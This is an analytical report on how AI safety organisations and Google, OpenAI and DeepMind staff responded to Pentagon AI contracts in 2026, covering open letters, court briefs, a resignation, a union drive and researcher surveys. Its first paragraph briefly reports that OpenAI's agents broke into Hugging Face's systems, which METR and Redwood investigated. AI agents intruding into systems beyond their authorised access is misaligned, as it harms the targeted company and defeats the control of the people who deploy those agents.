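Sticking to technical work didn't protect every group from accusations of political motives either. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* presented their report as groundwork for a political campaign, partly by tracing people's old jobs, donors and EA Forum accounts. Such connections may be a reason to check a finding more carefully, but they don't make it false. METR's best defence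 is to publish enough detail for a sceptic to check its work.

Opponents can also use a company's own warnings against it. Foretek (2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank did this in its November brief against a rehearing. The think tank was probably the America First Policy Institute. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) reports that the institute had already argued in the same court in April that a supplier shouldn't decide when the country may use the supplier's technology to defend itself.

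The warnings do support part of this argument, because if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic says, a private company shouldn't be the only one controlling it. But they are poor evidence that Anthropic in particular threatens the supply chain, because any advanced model, including those the Pentagon bought from Anthropic's rivals, would carry the same dangers. A company that stopped issuing warnings to avoid this argument would leave the public less informed without making the technology any safer.

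### Deciding whether to speak

An organisation that waits until a war has started will be making this decision while its staff are angry or grieving. It would do better to agree beforehand on some questions, such as these:

1. Severity. How many people could this use of AI harm, how badly, and could anyone undo the harm?
2. Expertise. Which part of the proposed statement does the organisation know more about than a well-informed journalist?
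3. Effect. Who could act on the statement, and is there a realistic chance that they will?
4. Cost. Which of the organisation's other work would the statement put at risk?
5. Consistency. Would the organisation say the same if a rival state did this, or if the other party were in power?

Suppose a small non-profit that tests language models finds that one of them often confuses two Arabic names, and learns that an army uses this model to translate intercepted calls. The flaw could cause severe harm, and the people who found it know it best. They can send the results to the developer, the army and the public, any of whom might act. The non-profit may lose access to the developer's next model, but it should still report the flaw. It would pass the consistency test if it did the same for any army that uses the model.

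If the non-profit's staff also want it to demand a ceasefire, the harm at stake is even greater, but the non-profit has no special knowledge of the war and little chance of affecting it. The statement might also divide the staff. It makes sense for the non-profit to stay silent here, provided that employees may sign letters in their own names. *Politics is an EA blindspot* advises people who speak about party politics not to sound as if they speak for the whole of AI safety.

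A low chance of success doesn't always justify silence. If an organisation's statement has one chance in a hundred of persuading an army to add a check that would save 300 lives, it saves three lives in expectation. The organisation has to weigh those lives against what it might lose by speaking. If it would lose access to a model that it could otherwise make safer for millions of people, it might instead pass its finding to a human-rights group that has no such access to lose.

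An organisation can easily be dishonest about whether it treats all sides consistently, because nobody can check what it would have said about a different war. Keeping a written record of its reasons helps. If a non-profit notes why it published a finding about one army, its staff can look up the note when they find the same flaw in a system their own government uses.

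## Letters, court briefs and resignations by AI researchers

Staff at Google and OpenAI who object to their companies' military work have signed petitions, filed court briefs, asked for union recognition and resigned. They had their clearest success in 2018, when Google left Project Maven, and have achieved much less since.

### How staff pressure works

Employees can make a military contract less attractive to their company, although they can't veto it. Few people can build a leading AI model, so a company that loses 20 of them may fall behind while it looks for replacements, and those who leave may join a competitor. A public letter can also embarrass the company in front of its customers and put off recruits.

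A letter also shows employees what their colleagues think. Suppose 100 engineers object to a contract, and each would threaten to resign if she knew that 20 others felt the same way. If they all keep quiet, each thinks she is nearly alone, and none of them threatens to resign. Signing a letter is less risky than resigning, so 30 of them might sign one first. The other 70 would then know that at least 20 colleagues share their objection, so they would threaten to resign.

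Managers compare this pressure with what they would lose by refusing the customer. In an invented example, 50 researchers sign a letter, and management expects 40% of them to leave if it ignores the letter. Replacing each researcher who leaves costs $5 million, so the expected cost of ignoring the letter is $100 million. If the contract would earn $60 million, the company should drop it. But if dropping it also creates a 10% chance of government retaliation costing $2 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises to $260 million, and the company should keep the contract.

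When Google backed off military contracts under employee pressure in 2018, it risked losing little more than the Maven contract and some later defence sales. By spring 2026, its executives had seen the government blacklist Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, notes that Google can now tell its staff that refusing the Pentagon's terms would be a serious legal and business risk.

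*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that some AI companies cite the ethical concerns of employees or investors as a reason not to compete for Pentagon work. But it found little research on how much these concerns matter, and a firm could also use them as a polite excuse to avoid slow government procurement.

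The threat to recruitment may be weak among new graduates. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Those who had applied to companies they objected to often said they wanted the money or couldn't avoid unethical employers. One said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. The sample is too small to represent all students, and experienced researchers with several offers can be more selective.

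### Google's staff from 2018 to 2024

The main staff campaigns asked for different things, and the companies responded differently.

| Campaign | Demand | Support | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google petition, 2018 | Leave Project Maven | More than 3,000 signatures | Let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind letter, 2024 | End military contracts | Nearly 200 signatures | Did not agree |
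| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse two uses, mass domestic surveillance and killing without human oversight | Nearly 900 signatures by 10 March | OpenAI made a Pentagon deal within days and then amended it; Google made one in the spring |
| Google letter, April 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | More than 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Made the deal anyway |
| DeepMind union request, May 2026 | End use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli armed forces | 98% in a vote of one union's members | Rejected the request but offered talks |

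The employee petition probably led Google to withdraw from Project Maven. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) describes the withdrawal as a result of the petition. The order of events supports this, since Google's leaders first defended the contract and gave way only after the protest grew and several employees resigned. However, other companies took over the work, and the programme continued.

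Time magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. The signatories wrote that their concern wasn't about the geopolitics of any particular conflict, although they pointed to reports of Google's work for the Israeli military. This wording let people who disagreed about Gaza sign the same letter, but it didn't persuade management.

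Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says staff have less power now because layoffs have made them easier to replace and managers hope that AI will replace some engineers altogether. She also says that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find out who agreed with them.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

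The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" aimed to create "shared understanding and solidarity" across Google and OpenAI, according to the blogger Reece (2026). It said the Pentagon was trying to get both companies to accept what Anthropic had refused, by making each afraid that the other would give in. Its writers argued that this tactic would fail once people at the two companies knew each other's positions.

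The signatories asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for two purposes, which Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes as "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". The demand covered only these two uses, which Anthropic had refused, so employees needed to agree only about them to back a joint refusal.

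The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. They verified each signature but let people stay publicly anonymous, which protects employees from retaliation and still gives colleagues a reliable count. But an anonymous signature is a weaker threat, because executives can't tell whether the signer is a leading researcher or someone easy to replace.

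On the afternoon of 26 February, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google employees and more than 40 from OpenAI employees. The total soon passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, and about half of the signatories gave their names. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* puts the total at almost a thousand.

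The 900 signatures represent about 0.4% of the combined workforce of Google's parent company, which employs nearly 200,000 people, and OpenAI, which employs fewer than 10,000. Most of them don't build AI models, so the share among AI researchers must have been higher. More than 100 people who work on AI at Google also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for similar limits on Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder summarises.

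The joint refusal didn't happen. OpenAI reached its Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day after the letter passed 200 signatures. Employees at both companies knew by then that many of their colleagues agreed, but they didn't control what either chief executive would sign. The letter's narrow demand also made it easier for OpenAI to claim it had complied, because the company said it had similar red lines.

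The letter may have helped improve that agreement. OpenAI amended it on 2 March, after staff protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and outside critics objected to the wording. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". The criticism as a whole very probably led to the amendment, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the staff contributed.

### The researchers' court brief

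On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. Two weeks later, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) put the number of employees at nearly 50.

The employees told the court that the best AI systems available "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". They said that the government shouldn't have these systems for mass surveillance of Americans. As in Amodei's statement, only the objection to the weapons depends on the technology's present limits. They called the supply chain risk designation reckless because the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and chosen another company. In their view, the designation would also discourage researchers from openly discussing the risks of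 AI.

Support for Anthropic from Google and OpenAI employees is more credible because their employers could gain from its exclusion. The employees did have some interest in the result, since a government that can blacklist Anthropic can do the same to Google or OpenAI. They are well placed to say how often language models make mistakes, but few are likely to know how a weapon would use such a model. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that models such as Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside a drone. The researcher worried more that today's contracts would set the terms for later models that could run in one.

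Google and OpenAI employees made their case to the California court again in June. Briseño (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* that they described several risks of lethal autonomous weapons used without human oversight. Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic is weak evidence that the employees persuaded her, because she could have reached it without deciding how well AI selects targets.

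### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned on 7 March over the Pentagon deal. Oreskovic (2026) quotes her statement that AI "has an important role in national security", but she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". News Central TV's *OpenAI Robotics Chief Quits Over Pentagon Deal* adds that she was concerned about how quickly OpenAI had announced the deal and the lack of clearly defined safeguards.

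Several headlines overstated her seniority. The Next Web's *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) says she led the robotics and consumer hardware division, but The Decoder (2026) updated its article to say that other people headed both divisions and that she wasn't a researcher. OpenAI therefore lost an experienced hardware manager rather than someone who trains its language models.

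She also resigned five days after OpenAI amended the agreement, so her departure can't have caused the amendment. It could have affected later decisions by showing executives that a senior employee would leave over a contract. In early May, Fortune still counted only "at least one" senior resignation at OpenAI over the deal. Resigning shows that an employee is serious, but it ends her influence inside the company, where remaining staff can keep asking how it carries out the contract.

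### Google's classified contract and the DeepMind union

In April 2026, as news spread that Google was close to a deal for classified networks, Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, a much broader demand than the February letter's. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports more than 580 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The signatories argued that Google can't monitor a model on a network cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon not to use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

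Google employees signed a letter urging CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military AI work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They were also worried about inhumane uses, as Euronews' *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use* (2026) reports. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) put the number of signatures at more than 600, and a DeepMind researcher later estimated about a thousand.

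Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

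Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called it "shameful". The anonymous DeepMind researcher said the company had told employees so little that many colleagues hadn't heard about the contract and some didn't know about the letter.

Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's didn't. So Google's staff collected a similar number of signatures within a single company, but the resulting contract was weaker. One explanation is that the public paid much less attention to Google's deal. The Pentagon was also in a stronger position by late April. When OpenAI made its agreement, the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic and needed a replacement, but two months later Google was one of several companies willing to sell.

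In early May, staff at DeepMind's British offices asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, which would represent about 1,000 people linked to the London office, according to Fortune (2026). The staff wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US armed forces and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance.

Middle East Eye reports that 98% voted in favour in a ballot of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind. A company spokesperson said there had been no vote to unionise. Both statements can be true if only union members took part, but we can then infer little from the 98% about their colleagues' views. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that Google rejected the request on 20 May and offered to meet the unions through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service.

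A recognised union would keep its members and its right to negotiate after a protest ended. But a British employer that is legally forced to recognise a union only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The unions would still need to persuade or pressure Google to negotiate about its customers, perhaps by threatening a strike.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most detailed survey questions about military work come from 2019, when Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (17% of those contacted). They asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three military uses of AI. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.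 Most respondents (59%) supported Google's withdrawal from Maven, and 9% opposed it.

The survey also asked opponents of lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their employer decided to work on them. Of the whole sample, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Far fewer people at OpenAI and Google are known to have resigned in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because saying you would resign is easier than resigning, and because the survey question was about a decision to work on these weapons, while the companies sold general-purpose models and said they had limits on their use in such weapons.

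Two other surveys found more favourable views of defence work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked professionals with AI skills at US companies about working on Pentagon projects. Of the 164 who replied, 38% were positive and 40% neutral. The defence think tank RAND received replies from 1,178 software engineers, most of whom were comfortable with many kinds of military uses of AI. Only about 1% of the people contacted replied to each survey, so the respondents may be unrepresentative. The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, because an engineer may be willing to improve the army's supply system but not to build its weapons.

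In the same CSET research, professionals were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield or office ones. Those whose employers already had Pentagon contracts tended to be more positive about Pentagon work. Contact with the Pentagon may have reassured them, or people who disliked such work may have avoided those employers.

The largest recent survey ran in June and July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 replies from people who had posted AI papers online, a response rate of 7.6%. Asked how government funding for AI should change, respondents were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about healthcare or education. About two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Neither result shows how many would refuse a defence contract, and the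 survey ended before the dispute of 2026 began.

### How many signatories belong to the AI safety communities

The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" checked whether signatories worked for Google or OpenAI, but that does not show why each person signed. Some certainly belong to the AI safety communities. Others may have signed because they opposed the Trump administration, the war in Iran or military work in general.

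It would be wrong to describe all of the nearly 900 signatories as AI safety researchers. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked their respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3.4% named existential risk. If the signatories resembled that sample, about 30 of them would give the same answer. The real number is probably higher, because more than three quarters of the sample worked at universities or research organisations, while some leading AI companies employ whole teams to work on severe risks.

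A broader definition of AI safety would include more of these researchers. In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but Zhang and colleagues defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and more faithful to their operators' intentions. Under that definition, a researcher who makes a targeting tool more reliable is also doing safety work.

Turner's case is clearer, since he has published research on why AI systems might seek power. The April letter's warning about centralised power also matches a common concern in the safety communities. The DeepMind union's demands about Gaza and Iran are closer to older anti-war campaigns and to the work of AI ethics researchers.

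Campaign groups from the AI safety communities were not prominent in the court case. Lima-Strong and Hendrix list civil liberties groups, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, Microsoft and a federal employees' union among those who filed briefs in March, but not PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute. Those two groups mostly use other methods, so their absence from the list doesn't mean they were inactive. DeepMind's staff could also cite the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which the company had signed. Protesters against OpenAI's deal planted signs showing robot dogs on the National Mall in Washington, but AFP's photo caption doesn't name the organisers.

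### Narrow and broad demands

A narrow demand can attract people who otherwise disagree about military work. An engineer who is proud to work for the US armed forces and one who refuses to can both oppose weapons that choose human targets by themselves. The 2019 survey gives a rough idea of how much opposition depends on the type of work. About 58% of the researchers surveyed strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only about 6% strongly opposed work on logistics.

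The coalition in court agreed on even less, because its members didn't have to support Anthropic's red lines. Microsoft, for example, asked for a pause in the designation and a negotiated settlement. The researchers went further than they needed to by endorsing limits on surveillance and weapons while their own employers were selling or preparing to sell to the Pentagon.

A narrow demand also leaves out most of the military AI already in use. The February letter doesn't cover software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, the subject of the brief by the Center for Constitutional Rights and its partners. It also doesn't cover mass surveillance of people abroad, even though many of DeepMind's staff live in Britain. The words "without human oversight" exclude weapons that choose their own targets while an operator watches and can stop them.

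Khlaaf objects that the attention to company red lines hides the main problem, which is that generative AI invents information and is often only about 50% accurate. An average like this is a poor guide to accuracy on a particular task, but her point applies to both decision support and autonomous weapons. A supporter of the February letter could accept her point and reply that employees had only days to act, and that people who couldn't yet agree about decision support could at least agree about the two uses the Pentagon was asking for.

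The signatories of the April letter avoided most of these gaps by opposing all classified work. Their demand would also have been easier to check, because employees can usually find out whether their company has a contract for classified networks, but they can't find out what a soldier does with the model there. However, the demand also covered harmless uses, such as translating a repair manual, and Google could meet it only by turning down the whole contract.

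The April letter's broader demand seems to have lost few supporters. Almost nine in ten of the February letter's first 450 signatures came from Google. If that share held, the February letter had about 800 signatures from Google by 10 March, compared with perhaps 1,000 for the April letter. Some people may have signed in April because the narrower request had failed. Others may have had no objection to military work as long as Google could see how the Pentagon used its models.
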